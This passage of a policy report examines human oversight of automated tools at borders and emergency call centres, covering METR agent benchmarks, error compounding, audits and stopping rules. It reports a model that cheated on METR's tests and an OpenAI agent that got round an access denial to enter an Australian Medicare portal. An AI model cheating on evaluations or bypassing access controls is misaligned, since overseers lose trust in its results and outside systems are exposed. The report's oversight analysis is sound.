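| Canadian refusals | Not usually | Short notes | By applying again or going to court | A judge, on the written record | Months, or more than two years in *Ocran* |

Secrecy is most harmful when deadlines are short, because someone who waits to learn how a tool works before suing will usually be too late. A claim for judicial review in England must normally start within three months, but the request about IPIC took 13 months. In Canada, applicants have 15 days to go to court over a decision made in the country and 60 days for one made abroad.

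Courts can still object to secret criteria. According to Solicitors Journal's *CBC and GSD v Secretary of State for Defence* (2026), a judge quashed the UK government's refusals to relocate two former guards at the British embassy in Kabul in 2026. Officials had relied on unpublished guidance, which the men needed in order to know what evidence to send. The case involved no algorithm, but the same argument could help a visa applicant marked down by a hidden rule. It would probably help less with IPIC, because the people IPIC ranks for enforcement aren't necessarily applying for anything.

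Delay is worst for people who can't use their rights while they wait. A refugee with a faulty eVisa still has the right to work, but an employer who can't confirm it may hire someone else, and correcting the record nine months later doesn't restore the job.

Agencies can also easily pass responsibility to one another. ICE uses Mobile Fortify, but according to La Nación it doesn't own or operate the matching models, which belong to CBP. A local officer with a reference code would be even further removed from the models. Each body could truthfully say that another made the match, held the wrong record or chose to detain. This happened to the British twins in the Entry/Exit System, where the missing exit and the mistaken stop occurred in different countries.

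Finally, a reviewer often looks at the same record that caused the mistake. A landlord who doubts an eVisa checks it online again and finds the same wrong status. Even an official who knows about an error may not be able to correct it, as with the Helios watchlists. In 2026, the High Court ruled on the case of a Ghanaian woman detained at Heathrow in August 2023. It upheld Border Force's policy on "stop markers", which are instructions to officers to stop a traveller, but found that the Home Office had breached its own corrective mechanism, according to Solicitors Journal's *Rosina Davis v SSHD* (2026). The article doesn't say that software had created the marker.

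### Why court cases can't give an error rate

An error becomes a published case only if the person notices it, contests it and gets as far as a public result:

**published cases = errors × share noticed × share of those contested × share of those with a public result**

Suppose one tool makes 10,000 errors, and people notice 10% of them, contest 10% of those and get a public result in 10% of the contests. That produces ten published cases. A second tool that makes only 100 errors also produces ten if people notice half of them, contest half of those and get a public result in 40% of the contests. Secrecy reduces the number of published cases without making a tool more accurate, so a tool with no published cases may be very accurate, or its errors may be hidden.

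Case outcomes don't measure accuracy either. The eVisa claimants lost although the errors in their records were real, and a Canadian applicant can win because the notes were poor, even if the officer was right to refuse. Agencies can also prevent a ruling by correcting one record or by withdrawing a tool, which the Home Office did in 2020.

Even the 81,000 reported eVisa errors are hard to turn into a rate. If four million people held eVisas, there was about one reported error for every 50 holders. But one person may have reported several errors, and others won't notice a mistake until they next change jobs.

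An agency could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of all the tool's results against evidence from outside the agency's own records. The Home Office told the man who asked about IPIC that it checks a random sample of the data or rules every year. The ICO notice doesn't include the results of those checks or any indication of whether staff look beyond the department's own files.

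## AI agents working for long periods: tests and incidents

Checking a random sample of results works well for a tool that treats every case the same way, such as a passport gate or a ranking tool that scores every case on the same details. It reveals less about a general-purpose AI agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal and may take different steps in two similar cases. To find out whether a visa applicant's employer exists, an agent might search a company register, read the firm's website, save notes and pass a letter to a second agent for translation. If it wrongly notes that the firm has closed, every later step may rely on that note, and an officer who sees only the final summary has little reason to suspect the mistake.

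Passing work between agents creates more chances for error. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 types. Some agents withheld information another agent needed, while others stopped too early or checked the result poorly.

Border and emergency bodies have published little about using agents of this kind. The clearest documented cases are the call agents in Oregon, San Diego County and Snohomish County, which have a narrow job. The Home Office has tested language models on asylum work, but only to help with a single step. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarised interviews and saved caseworkers about 23 minutes per case. The department removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to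 the transcript. Caseworkers still made every decision. No border agency appears to have published a trial in which a general-purpose agent worked on live cases for hours without approval, so most of the evidence comes from AI companies and the researchers who test their models.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of such agents comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

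METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for two hours. In the tests, the agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit, and staff review suspicious runs afterwards. The whole evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks.

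A 50% success rate is good enough for comparing models, and it can be useful to a programmer who can test each result and throw away the failures. In a public service, the person affected often receives the result before anyone has tested it. A border gate that recognised only half of rightful travellers would be useless, and an emergency caller having a stroke can't wait while an agent tries again.

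Time horizons are much shorter when the standard is 80% success instead of 50%. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success but only about an hour for 80%. The following month METR corrected an error in its method, which changed its estimates somewhat. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the best 80% horizon by early 2026 at about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. At an 80% success rate, an agency that gave an agent 1,000 tasks of that difficulty would still have to deal with about 200 failures.

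Many public services would want an agent to succeed at least 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude Opus 4.6, this would give an 80% horizon of more than four and a half hours, but METR's estimate was about one hour. Because Ord's rule gave a figure far too high in this case, an agency that used it to estimate a 99% horizon could be badly wrong.

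### Why the newest figures are uncertain

METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. In January 2026 its set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the others. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem in June, because it sometimes tried to cheat on the tests. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

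| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR said it did not consider any of these measurements robust. The cheating matters more to a border agency than the time horizon does. METR's staff know what a correct answer looks like and can inspect runs that seem suspicious, but an officer who receives a completed case file may not be able to tell that the agent skipped the work.

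An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found the trend more reliable than the individual horizon figures. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift any one horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

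Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Many visa checks and emergency calls fall within that range. An officer's ability to process a file in two minutes is therefore weak evidence that the file will be easy for an AI agent.

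In November 2026, METR updated its tests, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models improve fastest on tasks where software can check the answer automatically, and judging whether an asylum seeker's account is credible is very far from that kind of task.

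### Results on real work

AI agents look less capable in figures from AI companies' own offices than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model but 35% at launching it. A similar gap could appear in a dispatch centre between an agent that watches for free ambulances and one that decides where to send them.

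Naam calculates from such company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He concludes that benchmark forecasts overstate what agents can do at work by a factor of more than 30. Part of that gap arises because METR's task times are for people new to a project, and someone who knows the project may finish much sooner. Even so, the gap is too large for an agency to rely on a benchmark horizon to predict how an agent will perform in its own office.

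Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. Someone who checks the work for only a few minutes a day could miss them.

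### How errors add up

Long tasks fail more often partly because they have more steps. If the steps are independent and a single mistake spoils the result, then

**chance that the whole task succeeds = (chance that one step succeeds)^(number of steps)**

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it took 100 steps to process each application, it would make a mistake in nearly two thirds of applications. To process 99% of applications without a mistake, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

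Real agents can do better than this because they notice some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs 90% of them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. But an agent can repair a mistake only if it can see it and undo it. It can repeat a database search that returned nothing, but it can't take back a refusal after the traveller has boarded a flight home, or recover ten minutes that an ambulance spent driving to the wrong street.

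*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were more likely to make mistakes when their input already contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. An agent that works from its own notes can keep rereading such errors for days.

A second agent can check the first one's work, but it may miss mistakes that it would also make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If the second agent in the example caught only 30% of the first one's mistakes instead of 90%, the chance of success would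 be about 50%, far lower than a manager would expect if they assumed the two agents' errors were independent.

Errors can also cluster in particular cases. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Clustering leaves more cases free of any error than the simple formula predicts, but it also means that retrying doesn't help in every case. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. But an agent that always fails on a third of cases can't succeed on more than two thirds, however many times it tries. At a border, the agent would mishandle the same people's cases each time, perhaps because their documents use an unfamiliar alphabet or their family names don't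 fit the form.

### Simulated fires, triage and supplies

Simulated emergencies resemble control-room work more closely than software tasks do. *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) puts teams of language-model agents in charge of fighting a simulated forest fire. The maps are large, the agents have different abilities, each sees only part of the scene, and the fire spreads partly by chance. The researchers compared several existing methods of organising the agents, without human supervision. All had serious difficulty with coordination, communication, spatial reasoning and long-term planning. The study didn't test experienced fire commanders, so it can't show how far below human performance the agents were.

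Triage tests are usually much shorter. In *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025) gave six language models written questions about which casualties to treat first after a disaster. Most models did better than guessing. Telling them to follow ethical principles made their answers worse, and so did prompts designed to mislead them. Each question contained the facts, whereas a paramedic at a disaster has to find them while patients get worse. The test is therefore better evidence that instructions can worsen a model's answers than of how an agent would perform over many hours.

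The clearest evidence about long runs comes from *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and nobody intervened. The best model made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but less in its worst run. Every model had runs that collapsed. In some runs, models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and in a few they became fixated on an irrelevant problem and rarely recovered.

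These models are well over a year old, and newer ones would probably do much better. The gap between average and worst runs still matters for emergency work. A shop can make up for one bad month with several good ones, but an agent that distributed blankets and water efficiently in nine floods and missed an order in the tenth would still leave people without supplies.

Some border work is less demanding than these tests. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because no problem depends on another. Sorting 1,000 visa files is similar, so an agent that starts fresh on each file avoids much of the compounding of errors. The danger is greater when cases share something, as patients shared ambulances in London in 1992. There, one wrong ambulance position affected the next patient and then the one after.

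### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it tried the Medicare statistics website, which is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The website denied its request, and the agent got around the restriction, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

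| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
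| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the access happened on 18 June. It was still 18 June in the United States at the time of the access.

The known harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company later admitted that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

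That admission doesn't create a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. OpenAI may not have foreseen that its agent would enter this portal, but as both provider and deployer it chose the task, the level of safeguards and the agent's access to the internet. Services Australia, which was neither, had no say in how OpenAI supervised the agent and could only have detected the intrusion on its own systems. It didn't detect it, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

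Both organisations were slow, OpenAI much more so. Services Australia checked the inbox for security tips from the public once a day, and took almost 36 hours to see the message. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Its staff found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so nobody could have stopped the agent while it was acting.

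The Medicare case was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised and entered other organisations' systems. These cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. A count of one incident among billions of runs may understate the risk, because many of those runs may have given the agent no chance to reach an outside system, and reviewers find only what they know how to look for. An agent in training with reduced safeguards is also a poor guide to a finished product that an immigration department might buy.

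A border agency's records could also be exposed to an agent the agency has never heard of. Border databases hold information about named people, and an agent could do more damage by changing an entry than by only reading it. If an agent altered an immigration record and a Canadian officer then refused an extension because of it, the applicant would have 15 days to go to court, so a warning that arrived after 83 days would be far too late.

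## Ways of keeping human oversight effective

A warning that arrives 83 days late cannot protect anyone, so an agency has to block the worst actions in advance and find other mistakes quickly. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an agency that puts a person at a screen also has to limit what the machine may do, give reviewers enough time, test them, audit the results and be ready to switch the machine off.

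### Limits on what the machine may do

A simple safeguard is to let software help people but never act against them. Canada's visa tools, for example, can approve an applicant's eligibility but can never refuse anyone. The visitor visa tool makes eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster, according to *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), from the immigration department (IRCC). The department spent about 15 million Canadian dollars over five years on all its advanced analytics.

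The EU's planned travel authorisation, ETIAS, has a similar limit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) bars national offices from ever deciding a case automatically because the applicant matches a risk indicator, and requires them to assess each case individually. Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reports that the system is unlikely to launch in 2026, so nobody knows yet how well this will work.

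The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* proposes letting border robots bring water or open a voice link to an agent, but not use force, detain anyone or threaten to do either. A robot would have to stay at least two feet (60 centimetres) from people and signal when the voice link opens and closes. That signal would have helped the woman in Huntington Park, who pressed an emergency button that didn't reach the police. One drawback of the proposal is that a robot that may not touch anyone can't drag an injured person out of a river.

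These limits prevent software from refusing people, but a tool that only approves can still harm those it doesn't approve, because they wait longer. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the Canadian government's assessment of the visitor visa tool with applicants' posts on Reddit. The government expected "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. Applicants wrote about weddings and job offers, and one pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for support. Another applicant had seen the official processing time rise from about 210 days to over 390. The posts show that sending a case to a person can be harmful if that person has a long queue, but they aren't a representative sample and don't show that the tool caused any of these delays.

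### When waiting does the damage

Requiring a person's approval makes sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as putting a traveller on a flight home. It makes less sense in an emergency, where waiting for approval may do more harm than the mistake it prevents. In that case, an agency can let the system act first if the action is easier to reverse than the delay. For example, an AI call agent should be free to transfer a caller to 911 immediately, because a caller who hangs up may not ring again, while a dispatcher can still cancel the ambulance.

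Forbidding the agent to close emergency calls protects only callers whose emergencies it recognises. It would be much safer to let the agent close only calls on a short list of subjects, such as opening hours, but this would limit how many calls it could complete. In Fairfax County, about 30% of non-emergency calls were simple questions or requests for information. If other places are similar, the agent could complete less than half the number of calls that some suppliers promise.

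Uncertain cases should go to a person, and the agency must decide what happens when no one is free. If no one can take an uncertain call within 20 seconds, an AI call agent could transfer the caller to the 911 line. A visa office could set a date after which an officer must take the oldest complex file first. Earthquake warnings can't wait even 20 seconds, so people can only approve the rules for them in advance.

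### Time and independence for reviewers

Managers can mostly work out how much staff time they need from the number of alerts and the time each check takes. At two minutes per check, the hypothetical border post with 100 alerts a day needs three hours and 20 minutes of review, not one hour. If it can't pay for that, it should reduce the number of alerts, because an officer who rushes through all of them will miss more.

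Agencies should also protect review time from other work. A written limit on time at the screen isn't enough, since staff at Border Force's monitoring screens exceeded theirs. The software could lock the screen after an hour and close the gates until a colleague takes over. That would cause queues when staff are short, but it would also show managers the shortage. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding staff who accept the machine's output quickly, so an agency shouldn't rank reviewers by the number of cases they clear.

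Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the machine's analysis. Canada has tried two ways of doing this. For visitor visas, Das and colleagues report, officers don't see the tool's analysis or know its rules. For work permits, officers see a neutrally worded label showing how the tool sorted each file, and their manual states that the groups don't indicate risk, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). Hiding the analysis seems better, since officers can't follow advice they haven't seen, and training has a poor record of preventing bias. However, neither document measures the effect on decisions. An officer who receives a file only for security checks can also still guess that the tool has approved the rest of the application.

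Officers who never see the AI's analysis can't correct it. Comparing their answers with the AI's afterwards and sending disagreements to a colleague would solve this. This takes longer, so it suits decisions that could lead to a refusal or detention better than routine approvals.

Agencies should ask officers for reasons when they accept a recommendation as well as when they reject one. Otherwise agreeing is the easier choice, as it is with the Home Office's IPIC tool. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, 100 alerts a day would add 50 minutes of work. An agency that doesn't have time for this could ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, as long as it selects them regardless of what the officer decided.

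### Known test cases in the daily work

Airports test their baggage screeners while they work. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag, and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of these images to retrain and pass an exam before returning to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the added images.

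That figure may overstate how well screeners find real hidden weapons, because some of the test images look fake. When the researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from the airport, the screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. In some, for example, a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. The raters had an hour's introduction to these flaws, so screeners at work probably notice fewer of them. But an agency should still treat the 88% only as a measure of how well screeners find test items.

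Test cases can also improve performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 25 of 250 displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 test displays and told the students the answer after each, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Spreading the tests out worked about as well as bunching them together.

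Later experiments in the same study suggest that the tests help by making targets seem more common, and mainly with targets that resemble those in the tests. When students searched for both T and O, the tests helped more with whichever letter appeared in them more often. A border agency that tested its officers only with young male impostors might therefore do little to help them notice an older woman with a borrowed passport.

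The evidence for inserted tests is better for people who search a scene, such as tower camera operators, than for people who compare two faces. Earlier experiments found that short bursts of frequent fakes didn't solve the problem in face matching. At a passport desk, inserted tests are useful mainly for measuring how many mistakes officers catch. Each test takes time, and the system must reveal that it is a test before anyone detains a real traveller or sends a real ambulance.

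### How many cases an audit needs

An audit takes a random sample of finished cases and checks whether each result was right. Suppose that 1% of results are wrong. The chance that one random case is right is 0.99, and the chance that all *n* cases in a sample are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditor needs a sample large enough to bring that figure below 5%:

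**cases needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − error rate)**

If 1% of decisions are wrong, an auditor must check 299 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 0.1% are wrong, the auditor must check 2,995. At ten minutes per case, the first audit takes about 50 hours and the second about 500. An auditor who recognises only half of the errors would need to check twice as many cases.

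An agency can find errors by reviewing far fewer cases if it samples from the group they affect. Suppose that 2% of travellers hold a certain immigration status and that the system mishandles 10% of them. Only 0.2% of all travellers suffer this error, so a random sample of all travellers would need 1,497 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. A sample drawn only from people with that status would need 29. Someone must first suspect that the system mishandles this group, and complaints are a good source of such suspicions.

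These samples can show that an error exists but don't measure its rate precisely. Audits also don't help much with extremely rare errors. The invented post misses one true target per million travellers, or one every 50 days, so an auditor would have to check about three million of the people it let through for a 95% chance of finding a missed target.

### Why the auditor needs outside evidence

Auditing only the alerts can reveal false alerts but not targets the software missed. To find misses, an agency can put staff on a test watchlist and have them walk through the gates. If the software misses 5% of targets, 59 walks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

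Canada's checks have a similar gap. IRCC officers fully review an undisclosed share of the visa applications that the department's tool has approved. This can catch wrongful approvals, but not simple applications that the tool wrongly marked as complex, which leaves those applicants waiting unnecessarily. Officers could find these errors if the department mixed some applications marked as complex into the routine ones without telling them.

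An auditor also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system itself. IRCC checks whether officers reach the same approvals as its work-permit tools, and says this ensures that the tools haven't introduced bias. The check can't ensure that, because an officer and a tool can agree when both rely on the same wrong record or unfair rule. At the UK gates, an auditor would have had to ask passengers for proof of their status to discover the outdated records. For a call agent, outside evidence includes the recording, later 911 calls and what the ambulance crew found.

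### Silent trials and stopping rules

Before using a tool, an agency can run it silently, recording its outputs while staff work as usual without seeing them. Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest trial did this for half of the calls that its software flagged. With a purely silent trial, the researchers could have discovered that the servers were too small before anyone relied on the alerts. But during a silent trial, callers don't benefit from the tool even if it works.

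Silent trials are less useful for tools that predict what people will do. An agency can record a risk score for every traveller and later see which of those it admitted overstayed, but it can't learn whether the people it refused would have overstayed. Silent trials also reveal little about how staff will react to the output, so the agency should run a second trial that shows the output to some staff, chosen at random.

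With a stopping rule, the agency decides in advance what result will make it suspend the tool. Without one, managers who have just spent a lot of money on a system can always find a reason to wait for more data. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose a call centre makes 20 test calls a week, each describing an emergency, and its agent normally recognises 95% of them.

| Suspend the agent after | False suspensions a year, if it still recognises 95% | Chance of suspension in a given week, if it has fallen to 80% |
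|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | About 4 | 79% |
| 4 or more misses | Fewer than 1 | 59% |

Stopping at four misses seems reasonable, since an agent that had deteriorated this far would have an 83% chance of being switched off within two weeks. The centre should also investigate any real missed emergency on the day it learns of it, whatever the test calls show. Das and colleagues report that Canada's visa tool is reviewed every quarter. A fault that starts at a random time between reviews runs for about six weeks on average before the next one, which would be far too long for a call centre.

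### Someone who can switch it off

A stopping rule needs a named person with the power to apply it. In a medical example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool for the conditions it gets wrong, tells the hospital's technical team and reports the fault to the vendor. A border agency needs such a person at each post, and another at headquarters who can suspend an update at every post that uses it. Giving two people the same job can make it unclear who is responsible, a risk the researchers found when they applied their method to a hiring system with two official overseers.

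The power to suspend a system is of little use if staff can't work without it. The 1992 crash of London's ambulance dispatch system was worse because nobody had properly tested the backup. Regular practice at working manually keeps skills fresh and shows how many people a suspension would require. It also reveals problems, such as the missing exit records after European airports returned to passport stamps.

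Logs allow an investigator to reconstruct a mistake. They should include the system's input data, version and threshold, what the officer saw and for how long, and the final decision. Canada's assessment of its visa tool describes audit trails and a log of overrides, but Das and colleagues note that many of the supporting materials aren't public. Publishing the override rate for each kind of case wouldn't help anyone cheat. Logs of faces and calls are sensitive, so the agency has to protect them and delete them once any appeal deadline has passed.

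Staff and the public often know about errors before managers do. After the Home Office gave border officers a form for reporting wrong watchlist records, reports rose to about 40 a day. An agency should expect such a rise and not treat it as a failure. Members of the public need a reference number and a person who can change the record before they next travel. The main drawback is the staff time required, and some people will make false claims to get accurate records changed.

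Outside inspectors can check whether any of this happens, as they did at the UK gates, and they should bring their own test cases. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. Repeating them after every major software update or change of staff would be a sensible minimum, though this could be expensive for a product that changes every month.

### A week at a small border post

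This invented post has automated gates and 2,000 travellers a day. Its software has the same error rates as the larger post's, so it raises about ten false alerts a day and encounters a true target roughly once every 25 days. The gates hold anyone the software flags until the duty officer arrives.

| When | What staff do | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|
| As alerts occur | The duty officer checks about 70 alerts, compares the faces before seeing the score, and records a reason either way | 3.5 hours |
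| At random times | The duty officer handles ten test alerts mixed in with the real ones | 0.5 hours |
| Monday to Friday | A second officer checks 12 random crossings a day against outside evidence | 5 hours |
| Tuesday | Colleagues on a test watchlist make five walks through the gates | 1 hour |
| Wednesday, in a quiet hour | Two officers close the gates and process everyone by hand | 2 hours |
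| Friday | A named manager reviews the past month's figures and complaints, and decides in writing whether the gates stay in use | 1 hour |

This takes 13 hours a week, not counting the officer who watches the gates live. That is almost twice as long as having one officer look at a log for an hour a day. After five weeks, the second officer has checked 300 crossings, enough for a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of travellers. The watchlist walks take 12 weeks to reach 59. The ten test alerts raise the share of alerts that are true matches from less than 0.5% to about 13%, so the duty officer has a reason to take each one seriously.

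The schedule's random checks delay 12 travellers a day who have done nothing wrong, and its five walks a week are too few to catch a sudden fault. Staff at the post also can't tell whether other posts have the same problem, so headquarters has to compare results from all of them.

### A week at a call centre

The call centre is the one described in the section on emergency calls. Its agent completes 70,000 calls a year without a dispatcher, or about 1,350 a week. It transfers every caller it is unsure about, and those callers go ahead of the ordinary queue. The schedule assumes 2% of callers whose calls the agent completes ring 911 within two hours.

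| When | What staff do | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | A reviewer listens to the agent's calls with people who soon afterwards rang 911, about 27 a week | 4.5 hours |
| Every day | The reviewer listens to a random sample of completed calls, 60 a week | 4 hours |
| Spread over the week, including nights | Actors make 20 test calls, some whispering, slurring their speech or switching languages | 3 hours |
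| Thursday | The centre switches the agent off for an hour and dispatchers answer everything | 0.5 hours |
| Friday | A dispatcher reads reports from staff and complaints from callers | 1 hour |
| Friday | A named manager applies the stopping rule and records the result | 1 hour |

If a dispatcher needs four minutes for an ordinary call, the agent saves about 90 hours a week, and these 14 hours of oversight use up 16% of that. This seems reasonable, but a centre that has already cut 90 dispatcher hours a week will struggle to find the staff for it. It also couldn't suspend the agent, because nobody could take the extra 190 or so calls a day. The centre should therefore keep enough staff on call to cover them. An hour's practice on a quiet Thursday does little to prepare staff for a storm, so the centre should also rehearse a busy night a few times a year.

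### When a human check isn't the answer

Critics object that human review is slow and inconsistent and can add its own biases, and experiments on people who check machine decisions support all three objections. These arrangements would reduce these problems but not remove them. Most of the evidence for the arrangements comes from laboratories and airports, and no study appears to have tested a full set of them at a border post or a call centre.

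Ben Green's objection that agencies keep human review so that a faulty system looks acceptable is harder to answer. Langer and colleagues make a related point, that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant with the law. An outsider can usefully ask an agency what share of inserted mistakes its reviewers catch and whether anybody has ever suspended the system. An agency that can't answer the first question shouldn't cite human review as evidence that its system is accurate.

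Full automation is better where the machine is more accurate than a reviewer who sees the same information, and where mistakes are small and easy to reverse. Approving routine travel authorisations meets both conditions, as long as someone audits the approvals. Earthquake warnings have to be automatic because a person would be too slow.

When the same mistake keeps coming back, redesigning the system is better than relying on more or faster human review. If outdated records send the same people to an officer on every trip, the agency should correct the records instead of hiring more officers. If false alerts outnumber true ones by hundreds to one, it should improve the software or narrow the watchlist before asking staff to review alerts faster.

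An agency shouldn't use a system if its mistakes can do serious harm, reviewers can't recognise them, and nobody has outside evidence to audit it with. Software that estimates asylum seekers' ages from their faces comes close to meeting all three conditions, because many of the young people have no documents to check an estimate against. Before using it, the Home Office should compare officers' decisions with and without the software on past cases where later evidence has settled the person's age.
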